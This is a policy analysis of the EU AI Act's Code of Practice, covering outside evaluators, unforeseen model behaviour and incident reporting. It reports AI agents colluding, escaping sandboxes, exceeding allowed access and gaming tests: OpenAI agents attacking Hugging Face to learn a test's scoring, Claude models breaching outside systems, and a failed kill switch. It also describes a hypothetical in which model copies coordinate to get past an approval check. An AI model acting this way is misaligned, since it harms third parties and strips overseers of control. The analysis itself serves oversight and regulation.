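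On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are research labs that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. Apollo's terms are known in some detail from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and from the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They fall short of the Forum's conditions:

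| | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Apollo's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same as senior employees doing comparable work, except for sensitive third-party data | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
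| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI gave the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack only six days on site, up from an initial two. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones, they warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

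The most doubtful term lets Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A remark that OpenAI would rather not confirm may be what an evaluator most needs to hear. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the programme because it is voluntary, but says it doesn't meet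 Altman's promise. That is hard to dispute on the published terms, because access limited to approved colleagues is not employee-like.

Staff also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But the case exposes a gap in the Code, whose example of protection from retaliation concerns staff who go to the authorities rather than to private evaluators.

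### When the company picks and pays its own examiner

Under the Code, the provider looks for the evaluator, agrees the terms and usually has to fund the work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Koivula and Tlaie say research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. AI evaluators may be more exposed to this pressure than Andersen was, since many are small and could come to depend on a single company. Their staff may also hold shares they can't yet sell in an AI company, or hope to work for one later.

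A ban on payments that depend on the findings deals with only part of this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed December 2025 standard for outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman says that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

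Bak-Coleman's best point is that an evaluator with no shares in the company, no job offer and no fee still needs the company to give it access next time. It may soften a report for that reason alone, and no disclosure form would reveal it. But he goes too far in treating such evaluations as clearly captured, because METR has published results that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, and OpenAI has invited it back. Still, OpenAI could have refused, and a newer group with less of a reputation would know that.

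EU law has stricter rules for auditing online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements*, part of a US government agency's report, records a proposal to go further and make AI auditors liable for falsely assuring the public that a company complies. Appendix 3.5 has none of these rules, although the AI Office could build the three restrictions on auditors from Article 37 into its scoring.

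Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. This is firmer than the Code in one respect, because the yearly duty is set by statute, while signatories to the Code take on the duty to use outside evaluators voluntarily, and whether it applies depends on the model and the risk. But an Illinois auditor would typically check whether a company follows its rules and whether its records support its claims, and might not test the model for dangerous abilities. A developer that operates in both Illinois and the EU could therefore need an auditor for Illinois and a separate evaluator for the Code.

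None of these rules changes who chooses the evaluator. The AI Office could assign evaluators from a list it had scored, and companies could pay for the work through a common fund. The Code doesn't provide for this. The Office would also have to judge evaluators well, and a bad choice would affect every company that was assigned evaluators from the list instead of just one. Even so, this is the most direct answer to Bak-Coleman's objection, because a company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by hiring somebody else.

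## How do the rules deal with behaviour nobody foresaw?

Outside and in-house evaluators both design tests around dangers they already have in mind, such as questions about viruses if they are worried about biological weapons, so they have no test for a danger nobody has thought of. General-purpose models make this problem worse because some of their behaviour is emergent, meaning it appears only when a model gets larger, gains new tools or runs alongside many other agents. Tests of a smaller model working alone may not reveal it.

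A developer may fail to foresee a capability, such as skill at breaking into networks in a model that was only meant to be better at programming. It may also fail to foresee a tendency, meaning something the model does without being asked, such as cheating on a test, or a use, such as a customer running a thousand copies of a model designed to work alone.

Laboratory testers have a fair chance of finding a hidden capability if they try hard enough at the right kind of task. A tendency is harder to find because it may appear only in rare situations. Unforeseen uses usually emerge only after release, when customers have had time to think of them.

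### A model that coordinates with its copies

Suppose a fictional company, Corvane, has released its model Corvane 3, and a freight firm uses 300 copies of it as agents to book lorries. Each copy has its own customers and has not been told to work with the others. The copies start leaving notes for one another in a shared delivery log. At first the notes prevent double bookings, and the firm is pleased. A month later, the notes also include wording that gets bookings past the firm's approval software, though nobody at Corvane or the freight firm asked for this.

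The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission says the Act's rules on models and systems cover them. Providers of systemic-risk models must therefore consider how their models behave as agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", so Corvane would have little official guidance for this case.

### Looking for risks that are on no list

When a signatory looks for risks beyond the four the Code names, it must draw on what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses (Measure 2.1). It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel.

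The Code's lists of possible risk sources can guide this search, and some entries are surprisingly close to the freight case. Besides collusion and evading oversight, the Code lists poor coordination and conflict between models. Its list of affordances (roughly, what a model's situation allows it to do) and other sources includes access to other AI models and interactions with them. All of these lists are explicitly non-exhaustive.

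So Corvane should have asked before release whether copies of its model might collude, and it has to describe in its Model Report how it looked for such risks. But the Code doesn't specify a test for collusion, and Corvane could have considered the possibility for an afternoon and judged it unlikely. It would also have had to work out what harm collusion might cause. The link is fairly clear here, because copies that help each other past an approval check weaken people's control over them, and loss of control is one of the four named risks.

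In the Code's preamble, signatories also recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. If the largest groups of copies that customers run have been tripling in size every six months, Corvane should consider groups of 2,700, the size they would reach in a year at that rate, as well as today's 300.

### Open-ended testing

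Measure 3.2 deals most directly with unforeseen behaviour. It requires evaluations to include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Testers give the model goals, tools and time, then read through what it did, rather than checking for a particular danger.

Corvane could have put a group of copies in a simulated freight office with a shared log and studied the notes after a week. The rule that tests must match customers' likely use gives it a reason to run such a test. If customers were already running rival models in groups, Corvane couldn't justify testing its model only one copy at a time.

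The Code sets no minimum for open-ended testing, such as a number of hours or copies. A small test is unreliable for a large deployment. Ten copies can form 45 pairs, while 300 can form 44,850. Most of those pairs may never interact, but a ten-copy test still leaves out nearly all the combinations that could occur at the freight firm.

Even with a single copy, behaviour too rare to show up in tests can be common after release. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of a million, testers who run 10,000 sessions will almost certainly not see it, but it will happen about ten times a day if the public runs 10 million sessions daily.

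The safety margin doesn't help much with unforeseen behaviour. Corvane's ten-task margin allows for a model being better at hacking than its score suggests, but Corvane had no collusion score to add a margin to. It could make its limit for overall risk stricter to allow for dangers it hasn't thought of. However, the Code doesn't explain how to decide how much stricter.

The Model Report's list of conditions that would invalidate Corvane's case for release is more useful. If Corvane had tested groups of up to 50 copies, it could have listed "customers run more than 50 copies with a shared log" as a condition. It would only need to know that it had no evidence about larger groups, not what might go wrong in them.

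### Watching the model after release

Once the model is on the market, Corvane must monitor its capabilities, tendencies and effects (Measure 3.5). If Corvane runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products. For other monitoring, the Code lists methods to take into account, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding bugs, and searches of public forums and known malware.

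The freight firm's booking service isn't Corvane's product, but if the copies run on Corvane's servers, Corvane may be able to spot the pattern without reading customers' messages, using metadata that shows, for example, 300 agents repeatedly writing to the same file. It could also monitor the model's hidden chain of thought for mentions of other copies, though that method may be getting less dependable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

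If the public can download the model's parameters, Corvane sees none of this. It has to rely on what people tell it or post online, and the freight firm has little reason to complain while its bookings go well. The European Commission has opened a channel for firms that build on a model to report its provider, but the channel is for alleged infringements of the Act, and strange notes in a delivery log aren't obviously an infringement by anyone.

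Independent researchers, who didn't write the company's scenarios, may notice what the provider and its customers miss. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the chains of thought where available. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. Signatories also normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

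A signatory is exempt from giving outside evaluators this access for a given risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. A model with a new tendency that nobody has imagined could probably still qualify, since qualifying depends on what the company foresees and on light benchmarks. The model could then go without outside evaluators before and after release, even though they might have found the danger.

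The Commission has shown some interest in monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the AI Office's first formal requests for information covered monitoring of how models are used, as well as security and external evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

### When a surprise forces a reassessment

If Corvane finds the notes, it will probably have to reassess the model, even though the model's parameters and tendency to coordinate haven't changed since release. Under Measure 7.6, the "reasonable grounds" for a reassessment include signs that the original one was materially inaccurate, and Corvane had wrongly assumed that each copy would work alone.

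The provider must then repeat the assessment. If it no longer finds the risk acceptable, it has to act, perhaps by limiting how many copies can share a log, or by withdrawing the model if that doesn't work. It should also check whether its Framework also fails to cover this behaviour, since its other models may behave in the same way.

Deciding when odd behaviour amounts to reasonable grounds is harder. Notes that prevent double bookings are hardly alarming, but notes that help bookings get past an approval check are, even if no harm has followed, because they suggest the company's assumptions about control were wrong. Providers see a lot of odd behaviour, and if they had to reassess the model every time, they would have too little time for the serious cases. However, the company making this judgement would lose business by restricting the model.

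### Qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel

The process described so far depends almost entirely on the provider, but Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel raise a problem itself. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview from the Future of Life Institute, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

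*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows panel members to prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 members on a panel of 60. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to close it or use its powers, which include demanding information, evaluating the model and requesting corrective measures.

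In the freight case, the panel would first have to find out about the notes, perhaps from a researcher or a news report. One firm's log probably isn't a risk at Union level, but the same pattern at forty firms in ten countries might be. The word "concrete" suits a danger that somebody has already observed, so the panel would struggle to base an alert only on a general worry about what large groups of agents might do.

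The panel may also struggle to get evidence. To request documents from a provider, it needs an appointed rapporteur (the member leading a task) and the support of a third of its members. The AI Office can refuse a request that it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. The rules provide payment for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts that experts prepare on their own initiative. An expert who suspects a problem that the AI Office hasn't noticed would therefore have to investigate unpaid, which seems a poor arrangement for an early-warning system.

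Unlike the provider's own duties, alerts can concern models outside the systemic-risk class. The danger in the freight case comes partly from the number of copies, and 10,000 copies of a small, cheap model might behave in the same way. If that model were below the compute threshold, its developer might not be looking for systemic risks. An alert could lead the Commission to designate the model, and all four Article 55 duties would then apply.

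Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the scientific panel that issues these alerts until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months.

The panel has since helped the AI Office in another way, by contributing questions to its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account of that November 2026 meeting mentions no alert. The panel's initial areas of work are evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons, and loss of control. These largely match the Code's list, although the Commission invited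 members to suggest other topics.

### Updating the rules after a surprise

The safety chapter includes no procedure for revising it, although its chairs asked for regular reviews and emergency updates. A new edition could take months to write, as the first did.

The AI Office could act more quickly by publishing a notice about model copies that coordinate. Signatories must take its relevant communications into account when they look for risks, so every signatory would have to consider the problem in its next assessment. Signatories have also accepted that they should interpret the Code according to its purpose and in line with the AI Office's guidance, so it is hard for a company to argue that a new danger doesn't matter because the drafters left it out.

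None of this binds Meta or any other provider that hasn't signed the Code. The Commission can adjust the Act's compute threshold by itself, but changing the definition of systemic risk would require new legislation.

### What does a provider owe for something nobody could predict?

That definition includes the phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Corvane's lawyers might argue that nobody could have foreseen notes in a delivery log, so they weren't a systemic risk and Corvane had no duty to deal with them.

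This argument is weak on the wording, because "foreseeable" describes the effects, not the behaviour that causes them. Although nobody predicted the notes, anyone could predict that agents able to evade people's controls might do damage. Once harm has happened it is "actual", whether or not anyone foresaw it. The definition also covers risks with a significant impact on the EU market due to the models' reach, without requiring that impact to be foreseeable. Signatories have even less room to argue, since they have promised to treat loss of control as a systemic risk for every covered model.

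"Reasonably" most naturally refers to what a careful provider would have foreseen, so a provider shouldn't be able to reduce its duties by refusing to think about a danger. The Court of Justice could disagree.

When a harm is of a kind that even a careful provider wouldn't have considered, the provider probably only has to search for it properly before it appears, because Article 55 requires companies to evaluate, assess and mitigate, not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. If Corvane had run large groups of copies for weeks and seen nothing unusual, the Commission would have trouble showing a breach. Corvane's claim to be surprised would be much less convincing if it had only ever tested one copy at a time while selling the model for use in groups.

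Once Corvane knows about the notes, it can't call the next case unforeseeable. If it publishes what happened, its rivals may not be able to either. Signatories must consider incidents and near misses involving "similar" models when they identify risks, and such an event can also trigger a new assessment. A model is similar if the company assumes, from the public and private information it has, that the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are materially the same as those of its own model. Signatories must also check the news, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, so they would find it hard to justify missing a widely reported one.

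How other companies respond to a published incident should depend on the details. Rivals can run tests based on a report that explains how the copies exchanged notes, but they can do very little with a vague statement about "unexpected agent behaviour". A provider whose model can't write to shared files might reasonably do nothing for now. No rule specifies how companies outside the Code must respond to someone else's incident, but the Commission could still use a detailed public report as evidence of what they should have foreseen.

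The agent incidents of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems, show how this could work. Soares describes the OpenAI attack as unexpected, but reports experts' view that it illustrated two risks policymakers had long identified, namely loss of control and the use of models for cyber-attacks. After such public accounts, a provider of comparable agents could hardly claim that an escape from a test environment was unforeseeable. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the separate question of whether the Act covers such escapes.

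This discourages companies from publishing full accounts of unforeseen behaviour, because doing so helps their competitors and gives the Commission evidence of their own failings. But if a company stays quiet, others may not foresee the same behaviour. The AI Office may learn of similar events from several companies in confidence. It could then describe the behaviour to all signatories, without naming the companies that reported it, so that all of them could foresee it.

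### Can scenarios find the unknown?

A sceptic could say that the approach fails for the dangers that matter most. The provider's staff write the scenarios, so they can include only what they imagine. Testers must try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attackers in those scenarios would. Risk tiers use capabilities that somebody already knows how to measure. The main exception is open-ended testing, which the Code covers in part of one sentence. On this view, a company could complete every step and learn a great deal about four familiar dangers but almost nothing about one nobody foresaw.

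The opposing view is that no safety law could do better. Lawmakers can't require a company to list something nobody has thought of, but they can require it to keep looking, act quickly when it finds something and tell others. By that standard the Code does fairly well, because it combines open-ended testing with monitoring, outside researchers and a broad duty to reassess.

The second view is right about what a law can demand, but it relies on there being enough time to react. The Code's own description of systemic risk includes harm that can strike quickly and is hard to reverse. Its time limits, together with those for alerts, look slow by comparison:

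| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Provider reassesses the model after learning of a problem | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| Provider sends the approved update to the AI Office | Five business days, with a possible delay of up to 15 |
| Provider holds back an outside evaluator's findings | Up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| AI Office decides what to do about a qualified alert | Two weeks from the complete alert |

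The provider can restrict its model on the day it discovers the problem, so it can nearly always act before the regulator. That makes the missing deadline in the first row the most serious weakness. A company can't fairly promise to understand a new behaviour within a week, but it could promise to decide within a few days whether to limit the model while it investigates. The Code could also set a minimum for testing models in groups whenever customers are likely to use them that way. In the freight case, even a modest test with a shared log might have revealed the first notes before release.

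## What must be reported when something goes wrong, including inside a laboratory?

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to tell the AI Office "without undue delay" once its model has contributed to serious harm. Providers can often deal privately with problems they find before then.

In July 2026, just before the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. The break-ins tested the reporting rules and started an argument about whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory at all.

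### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to harm to life or health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies because an operation is delayed, the model has probably contributed indirectly to the death. The part on critical infrastructure is narrow, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A hospital that gets its systems back after a week has suffered a serious disruption, but arguably not an irreversible one.

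The definition refers to AI systems because the Act uses it for both finished products and models. The maker of a hiring tool can see what the tool did, but a model's provider may have to trace the harm through a product that another company built and runs.

The harm must also have happened. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a separate report of a "near miss", the Code's term for a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but didn't.

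### What a report contains and when it is due

Article 55 gives no deadline in days. Signatories of the Code accept fixed ones under Commitment 9, depending on what their model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
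| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

These are probably calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even without proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

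Providers must report a cybersecurity breach sooner than a death, probably because an attack may still be spreading and a few days can make a difference to other victims.

In the initial report, the company gives:

- the start and end dates of the incident
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and what evidence there is of its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
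- anything it recommends that the authorities do

If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it says so in the report. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. By then it must have added a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also have added any related patterns it found in its monitoring.

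"Resolved" means the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The company itself judges whether it has done this, at least at first, so a slow repair also delays the final report. The regular updates make this less of a problem.

Suppose that on 1 March the invented company Corvane suspects that a criminal group used its model in a hospital cyberattack that led to a patient's death. Corvane must report the break-in by 6 March and the death by 11 March. If the hospital has lost its systems permanently, Corvane must report by 3 March. It would be sensible to send one report by the earliest date that applies.

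The Code of Practice states in its preamble that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also says companies have to prepare in advance because, by the time they learn of an incident, the records that would explain it may already be lost or overwritten. Signatories must therefore keep track of relevant information beforehand, tell customers and users how to report problems, and keep the resulting documentation for at least five years.

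The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) doesn't mention cyber-attacks. The Act's definitions take priority over the Code's own terms, so a signatory could argue that a break-in leading to none of the four harms isn't a serious incident and needn't be reported. That argument is weak for a signatory because it has promised to interpret the Code according to its purpose, and the drafters clearly expected reports of cyber-attacks. Meta and other non-signatories could make the argument more easily.

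### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in July that two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They reached the internet through a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and then got into Hugging Face's live systems.

METR later investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Next Web's early account, they attacked to steal the hidden answers to the test. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. This difference affects how to prevent a repeat, and it shows why the Code lets companies send their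 analysis of the cause after the initial report.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

It isn't obvious that this meets the definition in Article 3(49). There were no reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of permanent damage to critical infrastructure. That leaves harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting, says the attack affected customers in the EU. If the agents obtained those customers' personal data, the case for a breach would be much stronger, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. The cost of investigating and repairing the systems might also count as serious harm to property,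 though the Act sets no threshold for serious harm.

Under the Code the answer is easier. A break-in by hundreds of agents at another company is hard to describe as anything other than a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Act applied and OpenAI had no reason to suspect its agents before 20 July, these dates follow:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July |
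| Initial report due | 25 July |
| First update due, if the incident is still unresolved | 22 August |
| Final report due, if OpenAI resolved the incident on 26 August | 25 October |

The initial report could have come before 25 July, so the date for the first update is the latest possible. The last row is only an illustration, using the day OpenAI published its technical report.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case this presumably means before its own role became public, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The officials didn't say when they were told or whether the companies had provided everything on the Code's list, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have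 met the deadline.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July. It had reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of its Claude model had got into the systems of three organisations it did not name. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports the company's explanation that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner for the tests. Anthropic said that Claude had not escaped from its test environment or deliberately tried to.

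Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 had also produced a malicious software package on PyPI, a public code library, which had run on 15 systems.

Anthropic's explanation makes the case less alarming as an example of lost control, but it doesn't remove the duty to report, which depends on whether the model's involvement led to serious harm, regardless of whether a person or a model made the first mistake. The explanation belongs in the analysis of the cause. A company can fix a misunderstanding about internet access by giving its partner clearer instructions, but it would need stronger technical barriers to contain a model that can break out.

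The seriousness of the breaches is harder to judge than in OpenAI's case, because the fifteen affected systems might be security researchers' computers or part of a company's payroll system. If the breaches were serious, Anthropic had to report each one within five days of discovering or reasonably suspecting it. Three months could therefore have passed after the earliest test, in April, without Anthropic missing a deadline.

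Awkwardly, a company that rarely looks through its test records faces fewer reporting deadlines under the Code than one that checks them every day. Signatories do have to keep track of relevant information about incidents, so the AI Office could treat a failure to look as a breach of that duty. But the Code doesn't specify how often a company should check its tests, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reviewing 141,000 of its own.

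### Does the Act apply before a model is released?

All of this assumes that the Act applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that companies and lawyers were already asking in April 2025 how far the Act covered the development phase.

Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This is unlikely to help commercial developers much, since they usually develop models to sell them.

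Article 2(8) is more useful to the companies because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model is placed on the market or put into service. The preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that this includes "product-oriented" testing, so a commercial motive doesn't remove the exemption.

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act separately defines "putting into service" for AI systems, which includes a company's first use of a system for its own purposes.

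Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to report to the AI Office, even if they were careless.

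A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission won't enforce the AI Act in the testing phase, but can enforce it once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier similarly said in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market.

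But Article 2(8) contains no such exception. The Commission can argue that attacking another company isn't a "testing activity", even if it began as one. That reading is natural enough, and Hugging Face's customers never agreed to take part in an experiment. But the virus comparison shows a weakness in the Commission's position. Laboratory safety rules are useful because they apply before anything escapes, which is the best time to prevent harm, and this argument would let the Commission act only afterwards.

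Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Commission would have difficulty applying this exclusion to an accidental break-in, because the Act defines such testing as planned trials outside a laboratory.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, read the exemption much as Scannell does, although they dislike the result. According to Boursorama, they complain that the Act doesn't apply to research, development or tests, and so leaves people and businesses in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments. Their view doesn't bind a court, but it makes the narrow reading harder to dismiss as an excuse invented by AI companies.

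### The model's status matters more than the escape

A better argument for the Commission than the one about escapes is that Article 2(8) exempts activity only before a model reaches the market. It therefore matters whether the companies had already released the models they were testing.

The Commission's guidelines count everything from one pre-training run as a single model. The Commission could therefore argue that once a company releases one version in the EU, any unreleased version from the same run is also on the market.

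| Status of the model during the test | How strong is the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Weak, because the exemption covers only earlier activity |
| Unreleased, but built on the same pre-training run as a model on the market | Disputed, since the guidelines treat them as one model |
| Unreleased, with a separate pre-training run, and released later | Strong during the test, though the company must later account for risks from development |
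| Never released | Strongest |

Euronews treated both cases as incidents with models that weren't yet on the EU market. That may be true of only some of the models. The Next Web's description of Sol as OpenAI's flagship suggests it may already have been on sale. Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available to a limited number of partners, which could count as placing it on the EU market if any of them were in the EU. But according to Boursorama, the US government had strongly restricted the distribution of Mythos outside the United States, so it may not have been released to any partners in the EU. The exemption looks strongest for Anthropic's internal model, unless it shared a pre-training run with a version on sale.

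Another argument relies on the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Including that word would be strange if nothing that happened during development could ever matter. According to Bloomberg, people familiar with the Commission's plans, which include formal proceedings, think the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

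On that theory, the Commission has to show that the company assessed the risks of its own testing badly, not that the agent had been placed on the market when it escaped. This seems the most promising approach for a model the company has released, because the provider clearly owes a risk assessment that covers development. It is less convincing for a model that never reaches the market, because Article 55 applies to providers, and the Act defines a provider partly as a company that places a model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of some models, but that doesn't automatically make them providers of every experimental model they build.

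Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work, such as writing code, which is harder to describe as testing. Apollo Research argues that the Act could apply to an AI system once a company deploys it internally, or when people in the EU, such as the company's own staff there, use output from a system running abroad. The Act's preamble, however, exempts a company's own model from the duties on models when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption might not cover a model that helps build a commercial product, and it wouldn't cover one that takes people's data.

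### What signatories promised about unreleased models

The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is much clearer than the Act about the period before release. Signatories agree that they should assess and reduce systemic risks during development, both "before and after" a model reaches the market. The light checks and the rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk also apply during development. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

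Under the Code, signatories use sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what software can reach, to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own parameters (Appendix 4.4). The agents at Hugging Face did something slightly different when they broke into someone else's systems. Still, it would be hard to cite a sandbox that failed to keep 700 agents off the internet as evidence of good containment.

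These promises help the Commission less than they appear to, because the Code is one way of complying with the Act and can't create legal duties for an activity that the Act exempts. A company could sign the Code, break a promise about an unreleased model, and argue that it hasn't broken the law. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI or Anthropic, because each relies on the Code to show that it takes its duties seriously, and the AI Office could reasonably trust the company's other assurances less.

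The arguments favour the Commission for models already on sale and Scannell for models that a company never releases. The models in between will probably remain in dispute until the Court of Justice decides a case. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, told Reuters in October 2026 that the Act covers these models' whole lifecycle, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. No court has confirmed the Commission's reading of the law.

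### Why the reports gave no full picture

On 9 November, Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked complete information. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and had just sent the two companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

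That last remark shows a basic limit of Commitment 9, since the deadlines start only when a company knows or suspects something. If hundreds of agents can organise an attack without their developer noticing, better monitoring would help, but shorter deadlines won't do much.

Virkkunen says in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that companies must always report any incident to the Commission, but Article 55 requires them to report only serious ones. A company could meet every deadline and still leave out dozens of escapes that happened to do little damage.

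There may be many near misses. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures in September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The law firm also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. In one case on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If the model did no serious harm in that time, the failure was at most a near miss, and the company did not have to file an incident report.

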